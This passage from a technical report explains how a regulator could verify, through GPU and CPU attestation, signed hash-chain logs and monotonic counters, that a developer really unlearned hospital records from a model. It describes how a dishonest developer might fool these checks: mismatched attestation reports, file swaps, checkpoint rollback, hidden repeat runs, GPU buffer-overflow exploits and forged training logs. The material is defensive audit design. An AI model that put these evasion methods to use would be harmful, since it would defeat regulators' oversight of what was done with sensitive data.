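Software can do most of this checking, but an auditor should consider where it runs. NVIDIA offers a local verifier inside the virtual machine and a remote attestation service that runs on NVIDIA's own computers. The local verifier suits a customer who rents a machine and wants to know whether to trust it. In the medical-records case, the developer runs the virtual machine, so a message from it that the GPU passed is only as reliable as the software that sent it. The regulator should therefore ask for the report and certificates themselves, or for the signed token that NVIDIA's service issues after checking them. NVIDIA recommends the remote service and warns that a local verifier may use outdated revocation data.

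Revocation also complicates checking a report long after the run, because the status service gives a certificate's status only at the time of the query. If NVIDIA revokes a certificate in June, a report from March will fail a check in July, even if the GPU was sound in March. The developer should therefore save the service's signed responses and the manifests with the report. The regulator can then tell whether the certificate was already invalid during the run or NVIDIA revoked it later, and ask whether the reason for the revocation affects the earlier run.

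### What the GPU report leaves out

A valid report identifies a genuine NVIDIA GPU, its firmware and its security settings, but not the training program, the data or the weights. The GPU runs whatever the virtual machine sends it, so its report would look the same whether the developer ran the full unlearning program or just added noise to the old weights. The GPU also normally produces the report before the work starts, when W doesn't yet exist.

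The virtual machine's own attestation and the log that its software keeps have to supply the rest:

| What the regulator wants to know | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|
| Is this a genuine GPU that NVIDIA hasn't revoked? | The GPU's certificates |
| Did it load the expected firmware? | The GPU report |
| Was confidential-computing mode on? | The GPU report |
| Did the software switch it to "ready"? | Software in the virtual machine |
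| Was the driver genuine? | The CPU report, with a check of the disk |
| Which program, data and weights were involved? | The CPU report and the software's log |

The entry about the driver is easy to overlook because the GPU report contains the driver's version and a hash of the firmware that the driver loaded. CENSUS points out that neither proves that the driver itself is genuine. A tampered driver could load genuine firmware and still interfere with the key exchange, and every measurement would match. Since the driver holds the keys, it could also pass them to the host, which could then read and alter everything in the staging buffers.

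The CPU report can cover the driver, but only if the developer builds the virtual machine for this purpose. On Intel TDX, the report contains a measurement of the machine's starting firmware and four registers for what it loads afterwards. CENSUS packed the Linux kernel, its start-up files and its start-up options into a single file, calculated the expected value of one register, and found the same value in the report. The driver may be elsewhere on the disk, so CENSUS suggests including it with tools such as dm-verity, a Linux feature that checks a disk's contents against a known hash. If that hash is among the measured start-up options, any change to the driver on disk either makes the check fail or changes the CPU report.

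The developer should also pin the driver version before building the machine. CENSUS tried NVIDIA driver 565 instead of the 550 that the deployment guide called for, and the virtual machine crashed.

### Joining the CPU and GPU reports

An auditor who checks the CPU and GPU reports separately may find both valid and still learn nothing about the run. Suppose the developer owns two servers. Server A runs the unlearning program in a confidential virtual machine but uses a GPU in ordinary mode, whose memory the host can change. Server B contains an idle H100 in confidential-computing mode. If the software on server A doesn't check its own GPU, the developer can submit the CPU report from A and the GPU report from B, and every signature will be correct.

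The auditor needs evidence that the measured virtual machine was using the GPU that produced the report. CENSUS faced this problem on Google Cloud in 2025. Intel offered a service that was meant to check a virtual machine and its GPU together, but it didn't work there because of compatibility problems, so CENSUS linked the two reports itself:

1. The client sends a nonce to a program inside the virtual machine.
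2. The program creates a new key and certificate. It requests a CPU report and puts the nonce and the certificate's hash in the field that software may fill in.
3. The client checks Intel's signature, the measurements, the nonce and the hash.
4. The client opens an encrypted connection to the program and checks that the program presents the same certificate.
5. The program confirms that the GPU is in confidential-computing mode, outside development mode and ready. It then obtains the GPU's attestation under a second nonce and returns the result as a signed token.
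6. The client has NVIDIA's remote service validate the token, compares its contents with a written policy, and uploads its work over the same connection.

The certificate links the two reports. The CPU report contains the certificate's hash, so the client can tell that it is connected to the measured virtual machine, and it receives the GPU result over that connection. The GPU report doesn't include the GPU's ready state, so the client depends on the program to check it.

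The program also creates the second nonce itself, so the client relies on the program's code to ensure that the GPU report is fresh. An auditor who reads the code can accept this. A stricter version would compute the second nonce from the auditor's nonce and the certificate's hash, so that the GPU's signature covered a value unique to the session. That still wouldn't stop a developer who could relay the request to a GPU in another machine and pass back the answer.

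CENSUS's method suits a client who is connected when the work begins, but a regulator who receives a saved record months later can't observe that connection. To address this, the software in the virtual machine can hash the GPU report and include the result in the single hash it places in the CPU report. The regulator can then see that the measured software had this GPU report when it requested the CPU's signature. On a server with eight GPUs, the hash should cover all eight reports.

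NVIDIA's remote attestation service now checks the GPU's report together with the measurements from an Intel or AMD virtual machine, according to the company's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, so the auditor doesn't have to run two procedures. The auditor should still find out how the service establishes that both sets of evidence came from the same machine, because checking them together doesn't by itself rule out the trick with two servers.

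### Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin

The unlearning run in the example needs eight GPUs, which must exchange partial results at every step over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs. Whether anyone can interfere with this traffic depends on the hardware generation.

| | Hopper (H100, H200) | Blackwell (B200, B300) | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs protected together | One, or all eight in a server | Up to eight | 72 |
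| Traffic between GPUs | Unencrypted | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Traffic between CPU and GPU | Encrypted, through staging buffers | Encrypted, through staging buffers or directly | Encrypted |

Gu and colleagues could test only one H100 per virtual machine. For larger jobs on Hopper, NVIDIA offers a mode called Protected PCIe, which assigns all eight GPUs in a server and the four switches between them to one confidential virtual machine. NVIDIA says this mode requires driver 570 or later and that its attestation covers the switches as well as the GPUs. Data crossing NVLink stays unencrypted, but intercepting it requires physical access to the server, which the developer in the example has. A device that altered partial results between GPUs would change the final weights, and every attestation measurement would still match.

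Blackwell GPUs encrypt NVLink traffic in hardware, but NVIDIA's software took time to support this. Nertney and Mandakolathur described protection for up to eight GPUs in August 2025. In *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user reported that NVLink didn't appear when they assigned eight GPUs to a confidential virtual machine. Someone replied that a later release would add the feature, and a user then confirmed that eight B200s worked with driver 590.

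Asad and Grunseid, of the company Confidential.ai, have since trained language models on eight B200s in this mode, including one with 41 billion weights. This is the closest published test to the example, and it shows that such a run is practical. But they measured only speed, leaving out the time that attestation takes, and didn't test whether the protection holds.

They also found that the protected mode blocks multicast, which lets the NVLink switches send the same data to several GPUs at once. Programs that rely on multicast have to use another method, which may add numbers in a different order. An auditor replaying part of an attested run should therefore use the same mode as the developer, or allow for some extra rounding difference.

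Blackwell GPUs can also read the virtual machine's private memory directly, without staging buffers, if the CPU, firmware and driver all support it. Hardware at each end of the PCIe link encrypts the traffic. The virtual machine must first accept the GPU as trusted. Checking the GPU's report is even more important in this case, because a GPU that passes by mistake would have access to private memory instead of a shared buffer.

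Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, extends the protected area from one server to a whole rack. VentureBeat reported from the January 2026 announcement that the NVL72 system encrypts every connection among its 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. NVIDIA describes the rack as a single security domain. The CPUs are NVIDIA's own Vera chips, so an auditor could no longer count on a second manufacturer to vouch for the CPUs. So far these are NVIDIA's descriptions of its own product, and what Gu and colleagues found about the H100 may not apply to it.

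NVIDIA now also offers "confidential bare metal", in which a model's owner runs a dedicated machine without dividing it into virtual machines. The company presents this as a way for AI developers to keep the data centre's owner out. A regulator, however, has to guard against the developer, who here controls all the software on the machine. Before accepting a record from the machine, the regulator would need measurements of all that software. With a confidential virtual machine, it would need measurements only of the software inside the virtual machine.

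## Recording program, data and weights in a signed log

The CPU and GPU reports identify the machine and the software it started with. To connect these reports to the forget set and the new weights, the software inside the virtual machine has to keep a log of hashes as it runs. It signs the log with a key the developer never holds, so the developer can't edit the log afterwards.

### Building the log

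In the medical-records case, the developer and the auditor could proceed as follows:

1. Before the run, the developer gives the auditor the source of the virtual-machine image. The auditor builds the image and calculates the measurement that the CPU should report.
2. The auditor sends a nonce. When the virtual machine starts, its software creates a signing key and requests a CPU report. It fills the report's free field with a hash of the nonce, the public key and the eight GPU reports.
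3. The software hashes the program, its settings, every file of training data and the starting weights, and logs these hashes before the program uses any of the files.
4. At each checkpoint, the software hashes the weights and the optimizer's averages and adds another entry.
5. After the last step, the software logs the hash of the new weights, signs the final entry and deletes the private key.

The first step works only if the auditor's image matches the developer's exactly. Two builds of the same source usually differ in a few bytes, because build tools insert timestamps, order files differently or download newer libraries. A reproducible build removes these differences. Without one, the auditor would have to accept the expected measurement from the developer, and a match would show that the developer's image ran but not what it contained.

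The signing key exists only in the virtual machine's protected memory and disappears when the machine shuts down. Because the CPU report covers the public key, the auditor can tell that a signature came from the measured software, unless someone extracted the key. The software could instead request a new hardware report for every entry, but that takes longer. On small models inside Intel SGX, Duddu and colleagues found that a hardware attestation took 23 to 32 milliseconds, while a signature with a key the software had created took at most 5 milliseconds.

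Each entry also has to be tied to the ones before it, or the developer could delete an inconvenient entry and leave the rest. The software does this with a hash chain:

> cᵢ = H(cᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the text of entry i, ‖ joins two strings, and H is a hash function such as SHA-256. The first chain value, c₀, is the hash of the first entry alone. Each chain value cᵢ depends on every entry up to i. The software should sign every chain value as it goes, so that an interrupted run still leaves evidence.

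### A sample log

The unlearning program takes 1,000 steps and saves a checkpoint every 50. Its log would have 25 entries, shown here with invented hashes shortened to four characters:

| i | Entry eᵢ | Chain value cᵢ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Start: nonce 7f3a, image 91c4, public key d20e, GPU reports 5b77 | 3e81 |
| 1 | Program a813, settings 0c5f, seed 1c9d | b05a |
| 2 | Forget set e64b (12 files), retain set 38d9 (40 files) | 77f2 |
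| 3 | Starting weights 4ab2, optimizer averages all zero | 19dc |
| 4 | Step 50: weights c370, optimizer state 62ee | f4a6 |
| 5–22 | Steps 100 to 950, in the same form | … |
| 23 | Step 1,000: weights 8d15, optimizer state 2bf9 | a9e3 |
| 24 | End: new weights 8d15, all 1,000 steps finished | 50c7 |

The hash e64b is the hash of a list of the twelve files' hashes in a fixed order. If the hospital and the developer later disagree, they can compare lists to find the file that differs.

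The auditor first checks the CPU report, compares its measurement with the auditor's own build of the image, and recalculates the hash in the free field from the nonce, the public key and the GPU reports. The auditor then hashes entry 0 to get 3e81, joins 3e81 to entry 1 and hashes the result to get b05a, and so on up to 50c7. If the signature on 50c7 matches the public key d20e, the measured software wrote the log. A laptop can do this in well under a second, and the auditor needs neither the weights nor the medical records.

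The auditor still has to compare 4ab2 with the model customers were using and 8d15 with the file the testers received. The hospital can hash its own copy of the records and compare the result with e64b, but this works only if the hospital and the program hash the same bytes. Training programs usually convert text to numbers first, which changes the hash. Chantasantitam and colleagues therefore treat preprocessing as a separate operation with its own attested record, containing the hashes of the data before and after.

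Suppose the developer ran the program on only six of the twelve files and later edits entry 2 to show the hash of the full forget set. The auditor then computes a different value for c₂ and every value after it, so the signature on 50c7 no longer matches. The developer can't sign the new values, because the private key disappeared with the virtual machine.

### How long the hashing takes

The software in the virtual machine has to copy the weights back from eight GPUs before it can hash them. The model's 140 gigabytes of bf16 weights, at two bytes each, come to 17.5 gigabytes per GPU. If each GPU can send 10 gigabytes per second over its encrypted link, copying takes 1.75 seconds. This rate is an assumption, and the developer should measure it on the actual server.

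A checkpoint for replay also needs the optimizer's state. Many programs keep a 32-bit copy of each weight and store both of Adam's averages in 32 bits. Together with the bf16 weight, that makes 14 bytes per parameter, or 980 gigabytes for the whole model. Copying it takes about 12 seconds. Twenty such checkpoints fill 19.6 terabytes, more than twice the 8.4 terabytes calculated earlier for 16-bit averages. Each GPU's share of one checkpoint is 122.5 gigabytes, more than an H100's memory can hold, so the developer would need newer GPUs or have to keep part of the state in the virtual machine's own memory.

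Hashing takes much longer than copying. Chantasantitam and colleagues needed about 27 seconds to hash the 15 gigabytes of Llama 3.1 8B with SHA-256 inside an Intel TDX virtual machine, which is about 0.55 gigabytes per second. Duddu and colleagues, who used the same type of processor, hashed a 49.5-megabyte dataset at about 0.51 gigabytes per second. At the first of these rates, the example would take the following times:

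| | Weights only | Weights and optimizer state |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 140 GB | 980 GB |
| Copying from eight GPUs | 1.75 s | 12 s |
| Hashing with one process | 4 min 14 s | 30 min |
| Hashing with eight processes in parallel | 32 s | 3 min 42 s |

With eight processes, copying and hashing twenty checkpoints would add about 11 minutes for the weights alone and 78 minutes for the full state. The developer can avoid most of this delay if the virtual machine has enough memory to hold a second copy. Training then pauses for 12 seconds per checkpoint while the GPUs send their data, or about four minutes in total, and resumes while the CPU hashes the copy. The copy has to stay in protected memory until the CPU has hashed it, because the host could change it on disk.

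When several processes split the hashing of the weights file, each hashes its own part, and the software hashes the list of results to get h(W). Anyone who later checks the file has to split it the same way, so the log should record how it was split.

### What existing designs sign and trust

The scheme closest to this procedure comes from EQTY Lab. As Petrie and Aarne describe it, keys in the CPU and GPU sign a record of the software that the machine starts with, and a session key signs any code and data it loads later. The auditor then reviews detailed logs of all the software and data. Developers may not want to hand over these logs, so Petrie and Aarne suggest that software inside the TEE could check the run against a rule, such as that it must use every file on the hospital's list, and sign a certificate that the run passed.

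AICert, from the French company Mithril Security, relies on a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component that measures a machine's software as it starts. A TPM stores measurements in registers that software can't overwrite, only extend. Extending a register replaces its value with a hash of the old value and the new measurement, as in the chain above. According to Mithril Security's *Attestation with Trusted Platform Modules*, AICert starts from a fixed image that anyone can audit. It puts hashes of the base model and other inputs into register 14 and hashes of the outputs into register 8. The TPM then signs all the registers with a key that the cloud provider has verified.

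AICert's checking function compares most of the registers with known values, but it has no expected values for a run's inputs and outputs, so users have to compare registers 8, 14 and 15 themselves. An auditor who only runs the function learns that the right software started, but not which data it used. Mithril Security's instructions also mention SHA-1 hashes for some input files. Researchers have constructed different files with the same SHA-1 hash, so an auditor should insist on SHA-256.

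Millet explains in *AICert v1.0* that AICert's TPM is virtual, so the auditor has to trust the cloud company that provides it. This could work if the developer rented the machine, but in the medical-records case the developer owns the server and would be providing the TPM that is supposed to check them. A TPM also doesn't isolate memory, so an auditor would want a confidential virtual machine as well. Millet presents AICert as a proof of concept for fine-tuning only.

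Laminator, the system by Duddu and colleagues, runs training inside Intel SGX and signs hashes of the trained model, its architecture and its training data. The auditor trusts Intel and the outside bodies that certify the datasets. The auditor's software also lists which claims each measured program may sign, which prevents a genuine program for measuring accuracy, for example, from signing a claim about training. Duddu and colleagues tested Laminator only on CPUs. Their largest model had about 15 million weights, and the example model has almost 5,000 times as many.

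A model's history often extends over several runs, so *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) links the records of those runs. It places a small monitoring program next to each training job in an Intel TDX virtual machine. The program signs a record of the job's inputs, outputs and system with a key created in the TEE, then sends the record to a public log. Each record includes the hashes of the records that came with the inputs, so an auditor could trace the unlearned model back to the run that produced W₀, if that run also has a record.

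Atlas doesn't cover the GPU. Spoczynski and colleagues acknowledge that support for attesting GPUs was limited and expect confidential GPU computing to fill the gap. In their tests, which included fine-tuning BERT, a small language model, Atlas added less than 8 percent to training time. Chantasantitam and colleagues cover the GPU in *PAL\*M*, which signs one report at the end of a fine-tuning run instead of a log of checkpoints. They leave training across several machines to future work.

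| Design | What it signs | What the auditor has to trust | Gap in the medical-records case |
|---|---|---|---|
| EQTY, as described by Petrie and Aarne | Starting software, then code and data as the machine loads them | CPU and GPU makers | The auditor sees detailed logs |
| AICert | Software image, inputs, outputs | Cloud provider and its virtual TPM | The developer owns the server |
| Laminator | Training data, architecture, trained model | Intel and outside certifiers | No GPU support |
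| Atlas | Inputs, outputs, system details and earlier records | Intel and the operator of the public log | GPU outside the protected area |
| *PAL\*M* | Operation, settings, data, old and new weights, GPU report | Intel and NVIDIA | No checkpoints; tested on one GPU |

A developer who wants to cheat any of these designs will look for code or data that the software uses without hashing.

### Code and data that escape the hashes

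Suppose the image contains a start-up script that downloads the latest unlearning program from the developer's website. The auditor builds the image and gets the expected measurement, and every signature is valid, but the script could have downloaded anything. The log doesn't show what it downloaded unless the software hashed the download. To discover the problem, the auditor has to find the script in the image's source or notice that two runs with the same inputs produced very different weights.

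The simplest remedy is to put all code in the image and block the virtual machine's network access except to the log. AICert does part of this by adding its software packages to the disk image when Mithril Security builds it, and recording their identifiers for later checks. If the developer has to load code later, the software should hash it and log the hash before running it, as in EQTY's scheme.

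Some files that look like data can contain code. A file in an older PyTorch format for saved weights can run commands when a program opens it, so W₀ should be in a format that stores only numbers. Settings files carry a similar risk, because some programs treat part of them as code.

The training files are usually on a disk that the host controls. If the software hashes the forget set before training and the program reads it again once training starts, the host can replace the files in between. The log then contains the hash of the real records, even though the program trained on harmless data. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use attack.

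Laminator prevents it by hashing each file while reading it into protected memory. The program then uses only that copy. This works for the forget set, since several thousand medical records take up little space, but the retain set may be too large. Programs often leave large datasets on disk and read records in random order as needed.

For this case, Chantasantitam and colleagues hash each record at the moment the program reads it. An ordinary hash chain would give a different result for every shuffled order, so they use a multiset hash, which doesn't depend on order:

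> MSH = h(b₁)^m₁ × h(b₂)^m₂ × … × h(bₙ)^mₙ

Here bⱼ is record j joined to its position in the dataset, h turns bⱼ into a large number, and mⱼ is the number of times the program read record j. The software does the multiplication modulo a 2,048-bit prime, so the result always has the same size. If the program makes three passes through the data, each mⱼ should be 3, and the auditor can calculate the expected result from the value for one pass. If the host returns record 8 when the program asks for record 7, the software joins the text of record 8 to position 7, and the result doesn't match the expected one.

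The multiset hash doesn't show the order in which the program requested records, but the auditor can work that out from the logged program and seed. The program could also read a record and then leave it out of the batch, so the auditor still has to read its source code.

In the tests by Chantasantitam and colleagues, hashing took about 2.4 milliseconds per record, regardless of model size. Five thousand medical records would add about 12 seconds per pass. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on about 52,000 records took 1.4 percent longer with measurement than without. The hospital will probably have an ordinary hash of its records instead of a multiset hash. The software can calculate both from the same copy and sign the pair, so the auditor can match one with the other.

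### Restarts from an old state

Suppose the server loses power at step 630. The signing key is lost, so the restarted virtual machine creates a new one and obtains a new CPU report under a new nonce. The first entry of the new log should contain the last chain value of the old log, to connect the two. Before resuming from the step 600 checkpoint, the software should check that the checkpoint's hash matches the one in the old log.

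A dishonest developer can exploit this procedure, because the host stores the checkpoints and can supply any of them. Suppose the developer finds at step 600 that unlearning has damaged the model's other abilities. They switch off the server, supply the checkpoint from step 300 and the log up to that point, and continue with gentler settings. The old checkpoint is genuine, so its hash and signatures are valid. If the auditor receives only the new log, it looks like the log of a run that crashed at step 300. The auditor can detect the fraud only by also obtaining the abandoned entries and seeing that two different entries follow the same chain value.

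A monotonic counter, which can only go up, prevents this. The software raises the counter by one at each checkpoint and logs the new value. Before resuming, it compares the counter with the number in the checkpoint. After step 600 the counter is at 12, but the checkpoint from step 300 contains the number 6, so the software stops. Petrie and Aarne describe the same idea for firmware, where a device accepts only versions numbered above a value in its secure memory.

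The counter has to be somewhere the developer can't reset it, so the regulator or an independent log service could run it. A file on the server's disk wouldn't work, because the host could restore an old copy. Whoever runs the counter would sign each counter value together with the current chain value and a fresh nonce from the software, so the host can't replay an old answer.

A run may also crash by accident after the software saves a checkpoint but before it raises the counter. The software can allow for this by accepting a checkpoint one ahead of the counter, but a developer could then run the latest segment several times and keep the version they liked best. To limit the benefit of doing this, the software should require the original seed and settings after every restart, so that repeating a segment gives almost the same weights.

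### Several runs and one report

A developer can also run the whole procedure many times and submit only the best result. Every log is genuine, and nothing in the submitted one reveals that others exist. The new weights did come from the declared program, so the record itself is true, but the tests of those weights become less convincing. Suppose an unlearning method doesn't work, but a model it produces has a 5 percent chance of passing the regulator's test by luck. If the developer makes twenty independent attempts, the chance that at least one passes is

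> 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

The software should register each run before it starts and close the registration when the run finishes or fails, so that the regulator can see unreported runs. If the regulator finds twenty registrations and receives one log, it can ask about the other nineteen runs. The software should not begin training until the log service returns a signed receipt, because a developer who could register afterwards would register only the successful run.

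The log service must not be able to delete entries unnoticed. Atlas uses a modified version of Rekor, an open-source log made for software releases. It arranges the entries in a Merkle tree by hashing them in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until one root hash remains. Anyone who kept an earlier root can check that the current log still includes every entry the log had then. Proving that one entry is among a million takes about twenty hashes, or 640 bytes. The entries can consist of hashes alone, so publishing them doesn't expose the medical records.

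Spoczynski and colleagues assume the log's operator is trustworthy and expect both model vendors and independent parties to run such logs. The regulator shouldn't accept a log run by the developer, who could show one version to the regulator and another to the hospital. Even with an independent operator, the regulator and the hospital should compare the root hashes they receive. Mithril Security suggests putting AICert's certificates on a public ledger, but a developer who can choose after each run whether to publish its certificate can still hide runs.

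*AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a training platform that acts as a neutral third party, collects the hashes while each job runs, and produces a signed record for every job, so the developer doesn't choose what gets recorded. This works if the developer has to train on that platform. A developer with their own server can still start an ordinary virtual machine that registers nothing. Those runs would have no attested log, but the developer could use them to find a seed that passes the test and then make one registered run with it. The regulator can prevent this by choosing the seed itself after the developer has committed to the program and data.

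### Loading a program and running it

Like the CPU report, the log shows which program the virtual machine loaded, but not whether someone exploited a flaw in it during the run.

Suppose the unlearning program copies part of each record into a fixed-size buffer in the GPU's memory without checking the record's length. A record that is too long then overwrites whatever comes after the buffer. This may include a return address, which is where the GPU continues after it finishes a function. A carefully prepared record could therefore make the GPU skip the weight update for the forget set. A dishonest developer could leave such a flaw in the program on purpose and put the prepared record in the retain set, and the measurements and data hashes would still all be correct.

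*WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that demonstrated this kind of attack on GPUs. The WarpGuard system uses control-flow attestation, which records the path a program takes through its code and compares it with a map of the permitted paths. Researchers had already developed this for CPUs, and WarpGuard extends it to cover the GPU and the point where the CPU hands work to the GPU.

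Before the run, WarpGuard analyses a trusted copy of the program. It maps the permitted paths through each kernel, and lists which kernels each part of the CPU program may start and with how many threads. During the run, it records three things:

- the path that the CPU program takes;
- each kernel launch, with a hash of the kernel, its thread settings, the place in the CPU program that started it, and a counter;
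- the path that the GPU takes through each kernel.

A GPU runs thousands of threads at once, so recording each one separately would make the log far too large. NVIDIA GPUs group threads into warps of 32 that normally execute the same instruction together. WarpGuard therefore records one entry per warp and adds more only when threads in a warp take different paths.

The launch records address attacks that a kernel hash alone would miss. An attacker could replace the intended kernel with another of the training program's genuine kernels, or launch the right one with too few threads. In both cases the kernel would match its known hash, but the calculation would be wrong. WarpGuard's list of permitted launches is meant to catch both attacks.

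Lindenmeier and colleagues tested WarpGuard by reproducing the earlier attack. The kernel was supposed to call a function that added 1 to a number, but an overwritten return address sent the GPU to a function that added 10. Both functions were part of the genuine program, so a hash check would have passed. WarpGuard detected the attack because its map had no path from the end of the first function to the start of the second.

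The prototype isn't ready for the unlearning run. Lindenmeier and colleagues tested it with eight image-processing models on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots and similar devices. Recording each function slowed the models by a factor of 1.9 to 6.9, and recording every block of code within the functions slowed them by a factor of 15.5 to 120. Most of the delay came from the tools that insert the recording code. NVIDIA offers no public hardware feature that could record GPU execution paths faster.

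WarpGuard also leaves several routes open to a dishonest developer:

- It doesn't cover kernels that a program creates while running, as PyTorch can.
- It doesn't detect new code that an attacker writes into GPU memory. NVIDIA GPUs have no setting that marks memory as data only.
- It misses attacks that change numbers but leave the path intact, such as setting the learning rate to zero.
- A compromised kernel might alter the path records, because they are in GPU memory that it can reach.
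- The prototype collects the CPU paths without checking them, and a person has to compare the kernel launches with the permitted ones.

Another weak point is that the prototype hashes kernels with FNV-1a, a fast 64-bit function that isn't meant to resist deliberate collisions. An attacker could look for a different kernel with the same hash. A system for regulators would need SHA-256 or a similar hash function.

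WarpGuard trusts the operating system, the GPU driver and NVIDIA's CUDA software. In a confidential virtual machine, the auditor could check most of this software through the CPU report, if the image includes it. The auditor could also catch a skipped update by replaying the segment between two logged checkpoints and comparing the resulting weights, without needing to know which path the GPU took.

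## Attesting an unlearning run

A log like the one above shows that a declared program read certain files and turned weights 4ab2 into weights 8d15. That would be enough for a customer who had paid for fine-tuning. The regulator in the medical-records case also needs to know that the developer didn't pick a convenient forget set, that 4ab2 is the model the public was using, and that 8d15 has since replaced it.

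### Before and after the run

The hospital should commit to the forget set before the run. It hashes each record together with a random string, so that no one can identify records by guessing their contents and comparing hashes. It then arranges the hashes in a Merkle tree and sends the root to the regulator. The attested program checks its forget set against this root before the first step. This prevents the developer from dropping the most troublesome records without being detected and trying again if unlearning damages the model.

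The tree also lets patients check whether their records are in it. If the tree holds 5,000 records, the hospital can prove that a patient's record is one of them by giving the patient the record's random string and 13 hashes (416 bytes).

Comparing 4ab2 with the released model works only if customers could download it. Many developers keep their weights private and only answer queries over the internet, so nobody else can hash them. A dishonest developer could run the unlearning program on a spare model and leave the one that serves customers untouched. *Proof of Unlearning* (Weng, Yao et al., 2022) addresses this by running the served model in a TEE, which signs each answer together with the question and the hash of the weights. The regulator can send questions before the unlearning run and check that the signed hash is 4ab2, then send more afterwards and check that it is 8d15. It should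 use ordinary customer accounts, because a developer who recognised the regulator's questions could send them to a different model.

The hashes can also differ for an innocent reason, since developers often serve a compressed copy that stores each weight in one byte instead of two and has its own hash. The developer can compress the model in the TEE as well and log the step, so that the regulator can follow the hashes from 8d15 to the served copy. Any versions that the developer fine-tuned from the old model need their own unlearning runs.

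### How a developer could forge a training history

Thudi and colleagues showed that a developer can produce a log of a retraining run without retraining anything, by editing the log of the original run, which they call forging. Suppose the developer claims to have retrained the model without the medical records, and submits a forged log for replay. The auditor finds no medical record in any batch, and every segment replays correctly.

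Forging works because a training step averages the changes computed from each example in a batch, and different batches can have the same average. Suppose four examples would shift one weight by 2, 4, 6 and 8 units, an average of 5, and the last example is a medical record. Four other examples with shifts of 3, 5, 5 and 7 also average 5, so the developer can list them in the log instead. The checkpoints stay the same, and the step still replays correctly.

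A real model has billions of weights, and a substitute batch has to match the average change in all of them at once. Large batches make a close match more likely. Let σ² be the total variance of the changes that single examples call for, and b the number of examples in a batch. The chance that a batch's average is at least ε away from the average over all the data is at most

> σ² / (bε²)

With σ² = 1 and ε = 0.1, this limit is 10 percent for batches of 1,000 examples and 0.1 percent for batches of 100,000. Two batches within ε of the overall average are within 2ε of each other, so an auditor with a tolerance of 2ε would accept either one. Thudi and colleagues use this to prove that, for any tolerance above zero, a developer can enlarge almost any dataset until a second dataset that shares no examples with the first can replace it in the log. The proof assumes the developer can choose the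 batch size and collect as much new data as they like.

Thudi and colleagues found substitutes by drawing random batches from the remaining data and keeping the one whose step ended closest to the logged weights. They tested this on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. With batches of 1,000 images, the distance was about one millionth. It stayed below one ten-thousandth even when they drew from only 1,000 images, a sixtieth of the dataset.

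This search would take a lot of compute for a large language model, because the developer has to calculate a gradient for every candidate batch. Replacing 5,000 medical records over three passes, with 1,000 candidate batches for each replacement, takes 15 million gradient calculations if every record is in a different batch. If the original run took a million steps, honest retraining would take less compute. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) describes a later attack that avoids the search by replacing each example with the most similar remaining one of the same class.

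We therefore can't determine by replay whether the developer used the records, because the same log could come from honest retraining or from substitutions in the old log.

### When forging fails

The substitute batches in these attacks produce weights close to the logged ones, but not identical to them. Baluta and colleagues (2023), in *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, give conditions that an auditor can check on a checkpoint, and prove that exact forgery is impossible at that step if they hold. The conditions held at every checkpoint they sampled, including some that the earlier method had classed as forgeable because it allowed a small error. They also found that small errors grow during training until the final models clearly differ. In a talk, Baluta proposed the test as a way for courts to resolve disputes over copyrighted training data.

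Suliman and colleagues doubt that auditors can always insist on an exact match, since that may require the original hardware and software. They also note that the proof covers only the kinds of attack known at the time. They suggest setting the tolerance no higher than the error of honest reruns. They measured that error for several kinds of network, including transformers (the type behind large language models), and found that the known attacks often produced errors several orders of magnitude larger, so an auditor with a tight tolerance would have caught them.

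A better attack might still succeed. Suliman and colleagues show that, for some simple networks, infinitely many batches could produce the same step if examples could contain any numbers. But real data is constrained, with pixel values between 0 and 255, for example, and they conjecture that finding a valid substitute may be computationally infeasible. Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, prove under mild assumptions that a randomly drawn example is extremely unlikely to match a given gradient closely. That doesn't rule out forgery, because a forger can search for a match instead of drawing at random.

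This helps the regulator more if the auditor can repeat the run precisely. Srivastava and colleagues matched runs exactly only for models far smaller than the one in the example, so the auditor would probably need a tolerance. To set it, the auditor would first have to measure the honest error on the eight-GPU server.

### Recording the data during the run

A successful replay shows that the logged batches could have produced the logged weights, while an attested log shows which batches the program read when it produced them. The developer can't substitute another batch afterwards, however similar its effect, because the substitute would have a different hash and the signing key no longer exists.

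But the developer could prepare the forgery in advance. They could search the remaining data for batches that steer a new model towards the old one, save them in a file, and train on that file in a TEE. Every entry in the log would be true and no batch would contain a medical record, but the records would still have indirectly influenced the choice of data, because the developer used the old model to make it. Thudi and colleagues warn that verifying a computation doesn't stop someone from running it on forged examples. *zkUnlearner* (2025), a scheme that proves unlearning cryptographically, therefore includes separate defences against random search and against replacement with similar examples.

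In an attested run, the regulator can prevent this by not letting the developer choose the batches. As with repeated runs, the regulator should pick the seed, but only after the developer has committed to the whole dataset, including everything they intend to keep. The program has to use every example equally often. A developer could still tamper with the dataset before committing to it, so the regulator should ask where any recent additions came from.

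If the developer denies that the old model ever learned from the medical records, an attested unlearning run won't settle the dispute, because its log doesn't cover the original training. Weng and colleagues avoid this problem by attesting that training too.

### Proof of unlearning with SGX

Weng and colleagues built their system for SISA, which trains separate sub-models on separate shards of the data and divides each shard into slices. The program trains a sub-model on the first slice, then adds the other slices one at a time, saving the sub-model after training on each one. If a deleted record is in the fifth of six slices, the program goes back to the version it saved after the fourth and repeats the last two stages without the record. Weng and colleagues cite speeds 2.45 to 4.63 times those of retraining from scratch.

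The program runs in an enclave, as Intel calls the protected area in SGX. On widely used processors, an enclave had only about 94 megabytes of memory available to applications, so the data and saved sub-models had to stay outside, where the host could alter them. What Weng and colleagues call the authentication layer protects them with the following parts:

- a filter inside the enclave, which stores a short fingerprint of every record that the program may use;
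- a list that links the records to the sub-models trained on them;
- a code for each record and sub-model, with which the enclave can detect changes;
- a fresh random number for each sub-model, so that the host can't pass off an old version as the current one.

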